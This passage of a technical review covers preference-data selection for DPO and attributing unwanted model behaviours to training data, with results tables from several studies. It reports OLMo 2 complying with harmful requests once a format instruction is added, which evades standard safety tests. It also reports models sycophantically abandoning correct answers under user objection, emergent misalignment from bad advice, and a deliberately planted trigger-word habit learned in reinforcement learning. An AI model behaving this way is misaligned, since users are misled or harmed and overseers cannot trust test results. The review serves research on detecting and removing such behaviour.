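Four of the five groups tested their rule on a version of UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval prompts. The first three rows use GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline. In the last row, the baseline is the tested model before preference training, which is much easier to beat.

| Rule | Model trained | Share kept | Random pairs, same share | Selected pairs | All pairs |
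|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeeS | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 10% | 12.3% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 50% | none | 24.9% | 18.2% |
| Small-gap rule | Tulu 3 8B, fine-tuned | 10% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| LossDiff-IRM | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 64% | 75.9% | 87.1% | 78.4% |

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, BeeS scored 30.0%, against 22.7% for a random 10% of the pairs and 28.6% for the full dataset. Across two versions of the dataset and two versions of the model, its advantage over the full dataset was always close to four points without the length correction but ranged from 1.4 to 4.1 points with it, so some of the benefit seems to come from longer answers.

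Selective DPO's result is the hardest to interpret, because Gao and colleagues compared it with DPO on all the data rather than on a random half. The gain of almost seven points on Llama 3, or twelve on Mistral-7B, combines the effects of choosing pairs and using fewer of them. They also took ordinary DPO's scores from an earlier paper instead of running it alongside their own method. They chose the 50% share after seeing results on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, although a different judge had scored those answers. In a more controlled comparison, they trained four models on the easiest half of UltraFeedback in random order, and these too did better than models trained on everything. Leaving out the hard pairs therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the easy-to-hard order adds little.

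The small-gap rule gained 0.9 points over random pairs, which is less than the standard error of about 1.4 points for a win rate of 18% on 805 prompts. The gains on three other datasets, SHP, Skywork and RLHFlow, were 1.3, 1.0 and 1.3 points. Four gains in the same direction are better evidence than one, but the effect is modest. Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the selected pairs. They reported that these models did better than those trained on the full data in over 67.5% of cases, but their results table shows this in only 11 of 20 comparisons. All four reward models were worse at judging reasoning, and on Skywork, accuracy on that part of the test fell from 83.5% to 61.4%.

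LossDiff-IRM has the largest gain over random selection, at eleven points. It also did better than random selection on Qwen3-8B-Base (71.5% against 64.1%) and on three Pythia models. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the cut-offs for each model and a random subset has no cut-offs to tune. In their most convincing test, they trained Llama 3.1 on only the pairs LossDiff-IRM had rejected. Its win rate was 61.2%, compared with 75.9% for a random subset, though the rejected set was also smaller.

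Zhang and colleagues also flipped up to 40% of the validation labels, and in many cases training on the selected pairs still worked better than training on the full dataset. They attribute this to the middle pairs being less sensitive to noise. But flipping 40% of the labels cancels most of the information in the validation set, because the flipped labels offset most of the unflipped ones. The selection rule may work mainly by dropping extreme pairs, regardless of the direction the validation set gives.

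### BALIGN and the cost to general abilities

Kim and colleagues compared BALIGN with BeeS and Selective DPO on HH, the dataset of human comparisons. HH has about 43,000 training pairs on helpfulness and a similar number on harmlessness, and each method kept 5% of the pairs. General ability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, programming and mathematics. Preference accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

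| Training pairs | Helpfulness: general ability | Helpfulness: preference accuracy | Harmlessness: general ability | Harmlessness: preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 61.6 | 76.9 | 45.3 |
| All | 71.5 | 65.4 | 71.4 | 53.9 |
| Random 5% | 74.8 | 64.8 | 75.8 | 52.3 |
| Selective DPO, 5% | 71.7 | 67.3 | 71.5 | 55.8 |
| BeeS, 5% | 73.3 | 66.0 | 73.9 | 54.6 |
| BALIGN, 5% | 76.0 | 66.3 | 75.9 | 56.1 |

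Selective DPO reduced the model's general ability about as much as training on twenty times as many pairs. Training on all the helpfulness data mainly hurt precise instruction following, where the score fell from 80.6 to 70.7, and school mathematics, where it fell from 84.9 to 76.3. Factual knowledge hardly changed. BALIGN avoided nearly all of this loss and still matched or beat BeeS on preference accuracy. On the harmlessness data, however, its advantage over random selection was in preference accuracy, with no real difference in general ability. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the pattern was similar, with smaller losses for every method.

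The preference accuracies are weaker evidence than the scores on general tasks. With about 2,300 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so most of the gaps between the selection methods are too small to distinguish from chance. Preference accuracy is also a poor guide to the answers a model would write. It uses the total probability of a response, which tends to fall with every extra token, so it favours shorter responses. That may be why the untrained model scored below 50% on harmlessness. Kim and colleagues drew the sample of general tasks for BALIGN's similarity score from the same kinds of benchmark they used for testing, so abilities outside those benchmarks might not be preserved as well.

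In another experiment, Kim and colleagues sorted the data into five equal groups by reference margin risk and trained a separate model on each. General ability fell by 0.1 points with the lowest-risk group, by less than a point with each of the next three, and by 3.5 points with the highest-risk group. The highest-risk group also improved preference accuracy least. This group probably consists largely of pairs the model already ranked correctly, because the risk score counts positive margins three times as heavily as negative ones. At the start of training, DPO gives these pairs the same weight as any others, since it measures only change from the reference model.

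Grouping pairs by their vocabulary overlap with general tasks gave a different pattern. The pairs with the most overlap improved preference accuracy by 1.7 points and those with the least by 3.8, but both groups damaged general ability about equally. This goes against the idea that overlapping pairs interfere with existing knowledge, but it still supports leaving them out because they improve accuracy less.

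### Is the disagreement real?

Selective DPO and the small-gap rule conflict because they rank pairs by the same quantity from opposite ends. BALIGN only seems to conflict with the other rules, because it measures difficulty by the reference margin, which is a different quantity from the implicit gap.

Deng and colleagues ran the most direct test of the two directions. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways from three datasets, including TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. GPT-4 judged the results. The UltraFeedback win rates are measured against an older, weaker baseline than those above.

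| Pairs used | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest implicit gap | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit gap closest to zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit gap | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Largest external margin | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

The pairs with the most negative gaps, which the small-gap rule would select first, did far worse than random pairs on every dataset. Pairs with gaps close to zero, which fit Qi and colleagues' argument better, also did slightly worse than random. But pairs with large gaps weren't always best. On TL;DR, they scored 16 points below random selection, and on HH the pairs with the largest external margins did no better than random. Selecting pairs by a combination of the two scores avoided both failures.

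Qi and colleagues nevertheless found that selecting pairs with low gaps beat random selection, possibly because of the models they used for scoring. Deng and colleagues trained their scoring model on 2,000 pairs from the dataset they were filtering, and Gao and colleagues used half of theirs, so a negative gap meant that a pair contradicted the rest of the dataset. Qi and colleagues used released models that other developers had already aligned. For those models, a negative gap may only mean that the dataset's annotators had different tastes, and training on such a pair could teach a model something new. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits Qi and colleagues' finding that reward models trained on the selected pairs were about equally good whichever of three released models scored the pairs.

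The share of data selected also matters. When Qi and colleagues reduced it from 10% to 5% of SHP, the reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 62.8%, compared with 68.8% for a random 10%. Lack of data is an unlikely cause, because 5% of SHP is still more than 19,000 pairs. The pairs with the lowest gaps therefore seem to be harmful here too, and the next 5% seems to have compensated for them. That would also explain part of the difference from Deng and colleagues' test, which used a more extreme slice.

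How much the rules overlap also depends on the share of pairs kept. Suppose a developer ranks pairs by implicit gap and drops 10% from each end, roughly as LossDiff-IRM does. This removes every pair the small-gap rule would keep at a 10% share and, at the opposite end, many pairs BeeS would keep. Yet the small-gap rule and BeeS both beat random selection. A pair can evidently be useful in a small, uniform training set but unnecessary in a large one, so results at 5% or 10% don't show which pairs to discard when keeping most of the data.

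Qi and colleagues also report a direct comparison with Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues' method. Models trained with DPO on the pairs it selected had no better length-controlled win rates than models trained on random pairs on any of the four datasets, although reward models trained on its pairs were slightly more accurate on all four. This is weak evidence against Selective DPO, because Qi and colleagues describe it as favouring pairs with a large margin and low uncertainty in a reward model, which isn't how Gao and colleagues define it, and they kept 10% of the pairs instead of half. Kim and colleagues kept only 5% and found that Selective DPO beat random selection on preference accuracy in all four of their comparisons.

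### Whether hard pairs are too hard

Some evidence supports Gao and colleagues' capacity explanation. With Qwen-2.5 models trained on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, the best share of the data to keep, starting from the easiest pairs, rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. In Deng and colleagues' results, keeping only 10% of the pairs raised Qwen-2.5-7B's length-controlled win rate by 6.5 points compared with using all of them, but raised Qwen-2.5-14B's by only 0.2. Training on the pairs that a filter would remove seems to harm larger models less.

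Even so, the worst pairs may not be too difficult for the model to learn. Deng and colleagues found that the training loss fell as quickly on pairs with very negative gaps as on pairs with very positive ones, and stayed high only for gaps near zero. The model learned the negative pairs easily, but learning them made its answers worse. A validation loss can't distinguish difficult pairs from these harmful ones, because it measures how well training on other pairs prepares the model for a given pair. It will be high for a subtle pair, and also for a simple pair that contradicts the others.

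Gao and colleagues found that swapping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help, but this doesn't settle whether wrong labels cause the harm either. If only 25% of the pairs had negative gaps, for example, the swap would also have reversed 15% that the model had ranked as the annotators did. In a more selective test, they used a reward model to choose which UltraFeedback labels to correct. This raised the length-controlled win rate by only 0.3 points on Mistral and 0.9 on Llama 3, so wrong labels explain little of the harm unless the reward model missed most of them.

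If capacity matters, the value of a pair should depend partly on the model being trained, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it does. The sets their rule selected overlapped more between models of the same family than between families. Filtering by GPT-4's scores improved Llama 3.1 by about three points on AlpacaEval but did not improve Qwen3. However, Gao and colleagues found that different models learn pairs in a similar order, and Deng and colleagues found that implicit gaps from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters were strongly correlated. Both findings can hold if the order of difficulty is mostly the same across models, but models differ in how difficult a pair they can learn. A developer could then rank the pairs with a small model and adjust only the cut-off for the large one. When Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking,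 it did only slightly worse than with its own.

### What a margin leaves out

None of the five rules directly measures how good the chosen response is. A pair with rewards of −8 and −14 has a larger external margin than one with rewards of 5 and 3, but its better response may still be poor. This could matter a great deal, because Wang and colleagues found that chosen responses had most of the influence on what a DPO-trained model wrote, and Duan and colleagues found toxic chosen responses in HH.

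Attempts to filter for quality are older than the rules above. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura et al., 2024) used an external reward model to remove low-quality pairs. But a developer can't just set a minimum reward for the chosen response, because rewards are only comparable between responses to the same prompt. It would be safer to compare the chosen response with the answer the model being trained already gives to that prompt, and drop the pair if the model's answer is better.

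## Tracing an unwanted behaviour to preference data and removing it

The rules for choosing preference pairs rate each pair by its general value for training, but developers often want to remove one bad habit that a model picked up during DPO. Some of the several hundred thousand training pairs may have taught it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced such a habit in a released model to particular pairs, and retraining without those pairs removed most of it. The method failed when another group tried it on a different habit. Comparing the two cases gives a fairly good idea of when removing data can work.

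### Comparing activations

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Many broad features of a text, such as whether it refuses a request, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists. The method compares the direction in which DPO moved the model with the direction in which each pair pushes it:

1. Find a prompt p that the model answers differently after DPO. Call the old answer r₀ and the new one r₁.
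2. Feed the prompt with each answer to the model as it was before DPO, and average the activations at one layer over the answer's tokens. The difference between the two averages is the behaviour-change vector, v = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀).
3. Average v over many prompts that bring out the behaviour.
4. For each preference pair, compute the same kind of difference between the chosen and rejected responses, d = ā(x, y_w) − ā(x, y_l), again with the model from before DPO.
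5. Rank the pairs by cosine similarity, v·d / (‖v‖‖d‖).

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and v = (3, 1) for a model that has started to explain burglary. The pair with the break-in guide marked as chosen might have d = (2, 1) and a similarity of 0.99. With the correct labels, the same pair has d = (−2, −1) and a similarity of −0.99. A pair in which a long household budget is chosen over a short one might have d = (0, 2) and a similarity of 0.32. The ranking can therefore separate pairs that encourage the habit from pairs that discourage it, which a search for burglary vocabulary could not do.

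Cosine similarity ignores length, so two nearly identical responses with d = (0.02, 0.01) would also score 0.99, although training on them would probably change little. The score measures resemblance and, unlike an influence score, is not meant to predict the effect of changing the data. Only retraining can show whether the top-ranked pairs caused the behaviour. However, the method needs no gradients, so it takes about a tenth of the compute of a gradient-based ranking.

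### Contaminated pairs in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri tested the method on OLMo 2 7B because its developer, AllenAI, publishes the training data, the version from before DPO, and the finished model. The DPO dataset has 378,341 pairs. To make them, AllenAI collected answers from 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade the answers to each prompt, and paired the highest-graded answer with another chosen at random.

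Xiao and Aranguri's method can find habits that nobody suspected beforehand. They computed v for a random sample of real user prompts and d for a random sample of pairs, then grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns of similarity. Some groups were about style. After DPO, the model used about six times as much bold type and gave longer replies to greetings. A more worrying group showed that the model still refused harmful requests on their own but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction about format, such as a word limit. Safety tests that pose the harmful request by itself miss this. The method is a real advance on that of Min and colleagues, who had to guess at a bias before they could look for it, although a person still has to read the groups and decide which ones matter.

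To get a precise vector for this habit, Xiao and Aranguri had another model write 8,000 harmful prompts. They kept the 150 that drew harmful answers only from the DPO-trained model and only with the added instruction. As a check, they added twice the resulting vector to the activations of the pre-DPO model. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% on requests with the added instruction and hardly changed on requests without it. The vector therefore seems to represent this habit rather than harmfulness in general.

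In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was a harmful request, the chosen response complied, and the rejected one refused. These pairs were mislabelled in the same way as the break-in pair, but by an automatic grader.

Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched their labels, and repeated DPO from the start. They tested each model on 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with an added instruction, with 100 answers to each. GPT-5-mini judged the answers and agreed with a human on 90.6% of a sample of 500. The rate of harmful answers was close to zero before DPO and 7.6% after ordinary DPO. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after each change to the data.

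| Ranking method | Filter 3,000 | Filter 12,000 | Filter 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Toxicity, by a language model | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Activations | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |

With 30,000 pairs, the activation method did best. Filtering lowered the rate to 2.9%, 63% below ordinary DPO, and label switching lowered it to 1.7%, 78% below. Some of the effect of switching does not depend on the ranking, since switching 30,000 random labels also lowered the rate, to 5.0%. Wrong labels probably weaken everything that DPO teaches, including this habit. Compared with random changes of the same size, the activation method lowered the rate by 57% with filtering and 67% with switching.

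The other two rankings were better at picking out the first 3,000 pairs to filter. Gradient similarity did worse with 30,000 pairs (5.8%) than with 12,000 (3.1%), which Xiao and Aranguri attribute to gradients becoming noisy when a pair is unlike the test examples. But random filtering doesn't raise the rate much, so noise in the ranking can't easily explain the increase. Perhaps the extra 18,000 pairs included many that taught the model to refuse. The two training runs may also have differed by chance. The published margins of error, at most half a point, account for the choice of test prompts but not for differences between training runs. Random filtering gave rates from 6.7% to 8.2%, so a gap of about a point between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

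Filtering did not clearly damage the model's other abilities. The table gives scores for mathematics (GSM8K) and for following precise instructions (IFEval), and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Training of OLMo 2 7B | GSM8K | IFEval | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 53.8 | 65.2 | 14.4 |
| DPO on all pairs | 72.5 | 70.9 | 6.8 |
| Filter 30,000 by activations | 72.9 | 71.7 | 9.2 |
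| Switch 30,000 by activations | 68.2 | 73.7 | 11.2 |
| Switch 30,000 at random | 68.5 | 73.5 | 10.8 |

Switching the labels lowered the mathematics score by about four points and led to more refusals of harmless prompts. Switching labels at random had almost the same side effects, which suggests that many of the 30,000 labels had been correct. Min and colleagues found the same when they had people check high-scoring pairs.

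Xiao and Aranguri reduced harmful answers most by removing every pair that contained a response from any of four models. Of the 20 models in the dataset, these four were the most over-represented as writers of the chosen response in top-ranked pairs. In the most successful version, they scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 behaviour-change vectors instead of by the average vector. The rate of harmful answers fell by 85%, to 1.2%, and the GSM8K score was 74.2.

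This is a much bigger intervention than changing 30,000 pairs, because the four models had written more than 92,000 of the chosen responses, about a quarter of the dataset. Even the most over-represented model had only 1.4% of its chosen responses among the top 3,000 pairs, compared with 0.8% for the dataset as a whole, so most of the discarded pairs probably had nothing to do with the habit. When Xiao and Aranguri used the toxicity ranking to pick the four models, they removed only about a third as many chosen responses and still brought the rate down to 3.0%.

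These findings cover one behaviour in one family of models. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 shows the same behaviour more strongly, giving harmful answers in 25% of cases, but the retraining experiments used only the smaller model.

### A habit that no single pair teaches

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied the method to OLMo 3 7B, the next generation of the same family. They studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that every model in the study could answer, then challenged the answer in 11 ways, from a mild query to a flat demand for a correction. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

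Filtering out the pairs that best matched this change did almost nothing, even after 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs had gone.

The replication wasn't exact, because Blank and colleagues took the activations for the new answers from the DPO-trained model rather than the model before DPO. Xiao and Aranguri had also tried that version, and found that adding the vector raised harmful answers to only 19% instead of 29%. But the two kinds of vector pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.89, so this difference alone seems unlikely to explain why the 63% reduction disappeared in the replication.

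Blank and colleagues think the search failed because the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset and each pair looks neutral. Their evidence doesn't depend on the activation method.

The dataset contains few examples of the situation in which the habit appears. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one turn. A keyword search followed by an automatic check left 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact, and in none of them does the model accept a wrong objection. The chosen responses also don't show a general preference for agreement. A language model acting as judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's opinion. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

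A second search method, logit-linear selection, also failed. It adds an instruction telling a model to yield to social pressure, then looks for pairs in which the instruction raises the probability of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one. Under OLMo's normal training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made a model no more sycophantic than 25,000 random pairs did. The method did find effective pairs in another dataset, Tulu 2.5.

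Models trained on random subsets of one half of the data became more sycophantic as the subsets grew. The rate of sycophantic agreement was 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 31% with 75,000, which is about the rate the full dataset produces. A developer could therefore delete more than 70% of the full dataset and still get a model that is about as sycophantic.

### How neutral pairs can carry a habit

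In that half of the dataset, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote all 125,000 chosen responses, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the rejected ones. This recipe, called delta learning, assumes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two teacher models.

DPO can't restrict itself to quality, however. Let p_C(y) be the probability that the chosen model writes response y, and p_R(y) the probability that the rejected model does. Given two responses, one from each teacher, the chance that y₁ is the chosen one is

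p_C(y₁)p_R(y₂) / [p_C(y₁)p_R(y₂) + p_C(y₂)p_R(y₁)] = σ(log[p_C(y₁)/p_R(y₁)] − log[p_C(y₂)/p_R(y₂)])

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)] as the reward. The reward that best fits the labels is therefore high for anything the large model does more often than the small one, whether or not it is an improvement. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6% of the time, so giving in is one of the behaviours that distinguish them.

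To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 student models with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates of sycophantic agreement explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. When they swapped the original two teachers, so that the small model wrote the chosen responses, the student's rate fell to 0.6%.

Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the students might have been responding to the gap in ability instead. The OLMo 2 models help test this because the 7-billion-parameter version gives in more often (46%) than the 32-billion-parameter one (27%). The student was more sycophantic with the smaller model as the chosen teacher (18%) than with the larger one (12%), as Blank and colleagues' account predicts. But the ratio can't be the whole explanation, because two Llama teachers with nearly equal rates (26% and 24%) still produced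 a student that gave in 22% of the time. The formula also doesn't explain why training on ordinary requests would change how a model reacts to an objection it never saw in training. It only shows that the objective doesn't prevent this.

The sycophancy depends on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Six other methods that train on preference pairs made the model at least as sycophantic as DPO did. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised the rate of sycophancy to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's.

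Relabelling does not solve the problem. The model trained with the swapped teachers stopped giving in, but its accuracy on MMLU fell from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because many of its answers were too long-winded to contain a readable choice. Blank and colleagues instead recommend building pairs whose chosen and rejected responses come from models with similar levels of sycophancy. A developer can draw both responses from a large pool of models and let a judge pick the better one. Training on only the half of OLMo 3's data made in roughly this way gave a rate of 21%, which is better than 32% but still well above the 12% before DPO. The results were more encouraging for Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, where DPO on the original data, which came from a pool of models and a judge, lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. Using the same prompts with responses from the two Qwen teachers raised it to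 27%.

Removing data therefore works when a behaviour comes from examples that a developer can identify. In OLMo 2, the harmful pairs stood out because their labels contradicted refusals elsewhere in the data. In OLMo 3, almost any large sample of the pairs produced the same habit, so no ranking could have isolated its cause. But both studies found that the source of the responses mattered a great deal, and a developer can change the sources without knowing which pairs cause the behaviour.

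### Bad advice that spreads

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as wrong medical advice, often makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It usually comes from ordinary fine-tuning on single responses, so the data contain no rejected responses to compare them with.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, looked for the responsible examples with a mixture of the gradient and activation approaches. An ordinary influence score asks how an example changes the probability of a particular answer, and it often picks out examples that merely share words with that answer. Kowal and colleagues replace the answer with a direction v in the activations that represents a trait, such as malice. Write f_v for the model's activation along v on a test prompt. The rate at which f_v rises as training example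 i gets more weight is then

−∇f_vᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

This is the usual influence calculation with f_v as the measure. They also show how faster activation methods follow from it. Replacing H with the identity matrix leaves the inner product −∇f_v · ∇ℓ_i. Both gradients depend on how the parameters affect the activations, and ignoring that dependence leaves −v · ∇_aℓ_i, where ∇_a is the gradient with respect to the activations themselves. This measures how far the example pushes the activations along v. A developer can estimate the push without any gradients, as

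v · [ā(x, y) − ā(x, y′)]

where y is the training response and y′ is what the model would have written itself. For a preference pair, putting the rejected response in place of y′ gives Xiao and Aranguri's comparison, apart from the scaling. Their method is thus a rough influence score that ignores the curvature of the loss and treats every parameter change as having the same effect on all prompts.

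The approximation works best when the training data resemble the test. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half good and half bad, then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. The bad halves consisted of extreme opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. On all four datasets, Concept Influence reduced malicious answers more than ordinary influence functions did. The activation methods performed about as well as Concept Influence when the bad examples were opinions or medical advice, which are close to the test questions, but the simplest of them sometimes failed completely on faulty mathematics. A similar mismatch could be another reason the activation method failed on sycophancy, since the pairs in that dataset look nothing like a user disputing a fact. Blank and colleagues didn't try a gradient-based method, but their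 results with random subsets suggest that it would have done poorly too.

Kowal and colleagues also ranked the examples in a real dataset, the English part of OpenAssistant, of which 2–3% is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score on a conversation test from 38 to 67, but raised its harmfulness score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the simplest activation method ranked safest gave the same conversation score, with a harmfulness score of 0.8. The lower harmfulness may come partly from training on less data, because harmfulness rose with the amount of data in these experiments.

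In all of these datasets, good examples remain after filtering. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset with only bad examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, after which 45% of its answers to 44 general test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the data in different ways and trained 12 models for each condition, with different starting values and data orders, so chance differences between runs are much less of a worry than in the OLMo 2 experiment.

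| Fifth of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |

Bad examples differ in how much they affect the model. Removing the least influential ones made the model worse, presumably because the remaining data was more influential on average. Examples differed across the whole ranking, not only at the bottom. When Paulo and colleagues split the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained on one group at a time, the top group gave a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth, and the bottom group a rate about 20 points lower. How harmful an example looked was a poorer guide to its effect. Removing the fifth that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference.

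However, removing the most influential fifth still left the model very misaligned, at 40%. The examples are largely redundant, since a random 5% of the advice, fewer than 300 examples, misaligned the model about as much as the whole dataset. If something similar holds when bad advice is mixed with good, a filter that misses one bad example in twenty could leave enough to cause the problem, so a developer would have to find nearly all of the responsible examples, not just the worst ones.

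The rankings also varied from model to model. Rankings from two training runs of the same model were fairly similar, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for wrong advice about cars, and sometimes negative for wrong advice about careers and education. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with scores from a Qwen or Llama model, the effect was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. A small model can apparently rank preference pairs by difficulty for a larger one, but using one model's scores for another looks riskier for finding the causes of misalignment.

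Why particular examples matter remains unclear. Influential examples were somewhat more likely to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but choosing examples by those qualities changed the model less than choosing them by influence.

### When the model writes its own training data

In every experiment described so far, removing some of the data left the rest unchanged. This is not the case in online reinforcement learning methods such as PPO, because the model writes the answers it trains on. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains that removing an answer then changes both the data that follow and what the model learns from them. Suppose a model explains the break-in in 10 answers out of 100, and a faulty reward model gives one of those answers a high score. After the update, the model might explain it in 12 answers out of 100, which gives the reward model more such answers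 to reward in the next round. Removing the first rewarded answer would also remove some of the later ones.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, try to estimate both effects. Let Δ be the shift in the parameters that results from removing one answer from one training step. They follow this shift through each later step:

new Δ = (I − ηH) Δ + B Δ₀

Here η is the step size, H is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch, and Δ₀ is the shift at the start of the current round, when the model wrote its answers. The first term accounts for learning from the same data with slightly different parameters. The second term uses the matrix B to account for the change in what the model writes. Multiplying the final Δ by the gradient of a chosen measure gives the estimated effect of the removal.

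Liu and colleagues compared these estimates with real retraining for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.19 for one and 0.22 for the other. A simpler method that only multiplies gradients reached 0.06 and 0.14. Leaving out B made almost no difference, so they suggest that developers can usually ignore the change in what the model writes. They report that a filter based on this simplified score improved PPO, including in a test on making a language model less toxic.

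The case for ignoring B is weaker than it looks because the comparison covered only two consecutive rounds of training, which leaves little time for a feedback loop to build up. For longer runs, Liu and colleagues give a theoretical bound: after T rounds, the relative error from leaving out B is at most (eT)^α − 1, where α grows with the step size and the size of the gradients. Over 100 rounds, the bound is 32% if α = 0.05, but about 27,000% if α = 1, which is too large to be useful. The bound also assumes that the step size shrinks steadily after the removed answer. Even with B included, the correlation is only about 0.2, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

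*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether existing attribution methods can find the known cause of a behaviour. Nautiyal first used ten examples to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer one nonsense word with another. Nautiyal then trained the model for 1,000 steps with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. During the first 200 steps, some of the answers containing the second word earned a bonus. A good attribution method should pick out the answers that earned it.

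The methods found the training steps in which the model was learning something, but within those steps they were no better than chance at identifying answers that had earned the bonus. About 40% of the answers they ranked highest had earned it, compared with 9% of all answers, but ranking the steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, did about as well. This is because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards, and the bonus made rewards unequal, which produced larger gradients.

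Nautiyal then scored individual answers by the direction of their gradients, after correcting for each answer's probability under the model. In three training runs with identical settings, the AUC for recognizing answers with the planted word was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. When the second model generated new answers, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Someone with a single run could have concluded either that the method works or that it doesn't. The signal was more consistent for the planted word's own tokens, whose gradient pointed towards the behaviour in all three runs. In the gradient of the whole answer, the other words masked this signal, much as harmless words masked the toxic passages in Coalson and colleagues' pretraining documents.

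The experiment used one small model and an artificial habit, so other cases may be easier or harder. But the habit did have a removable cause. In an earlier, closely matched set of runs, Nautiyal retrained the model without the answers that had earned the bonus, and the share of test prompts that triggered the planted word fell by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of random answers had no effect. Nautiyal knew which answers to remove only because the experiment had recorded which ones earned the bonus, since the attribution methods had not reliably found them.

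## The cost of selection compared with exhaustive search

The surest way to learn what a forget set does is to unlearn it and measure the resulting model. A developer with unlimited computing power could do this for every possible set and keep the best. Influence scores and activation rankings replace most of those runs with estimates, which saves an enormous amount of computation. But DPO doesn't search for a forget set, so we can infer little from this saving about whether selective unlearning takes less compute than DPO.

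### Counting the runs

On SafeRLHF, Feng and colleagues used U2A to choose a forget set from 4,069 negative examples. Each example can be included or left out, so there are 2⁴⁰⁶⁹ possible sets, a number with 1,225 digits. Fixing the size at 1,024, the number U2A selects first for Llama 3.1, leaves about 10⁹⁹⁵ sets, even if every example gets the same weight.

A developer could instead unlearn each example separately, or run a greedy search, which tries adding each remaining candidate to the set, keeps the best one and repeats. Choosing 1,024 examples by greedy search takes 4,069 runs for the first example, 4,068 for the second, and so on. The table is based on an assumed 18 minutes per run, the time Feng and colleagues report for one epoch (one pass through the data) of gradient ascent with U2A on Llama 3.1.

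| Search | Unlearning runs | Time at 18 minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible set | about 10¹²²⁵ | Impossible |
| Each example once | 4,069 | 51 days |
| Greedy choice of 1,024 examples | 3,642,880 | 125 years |

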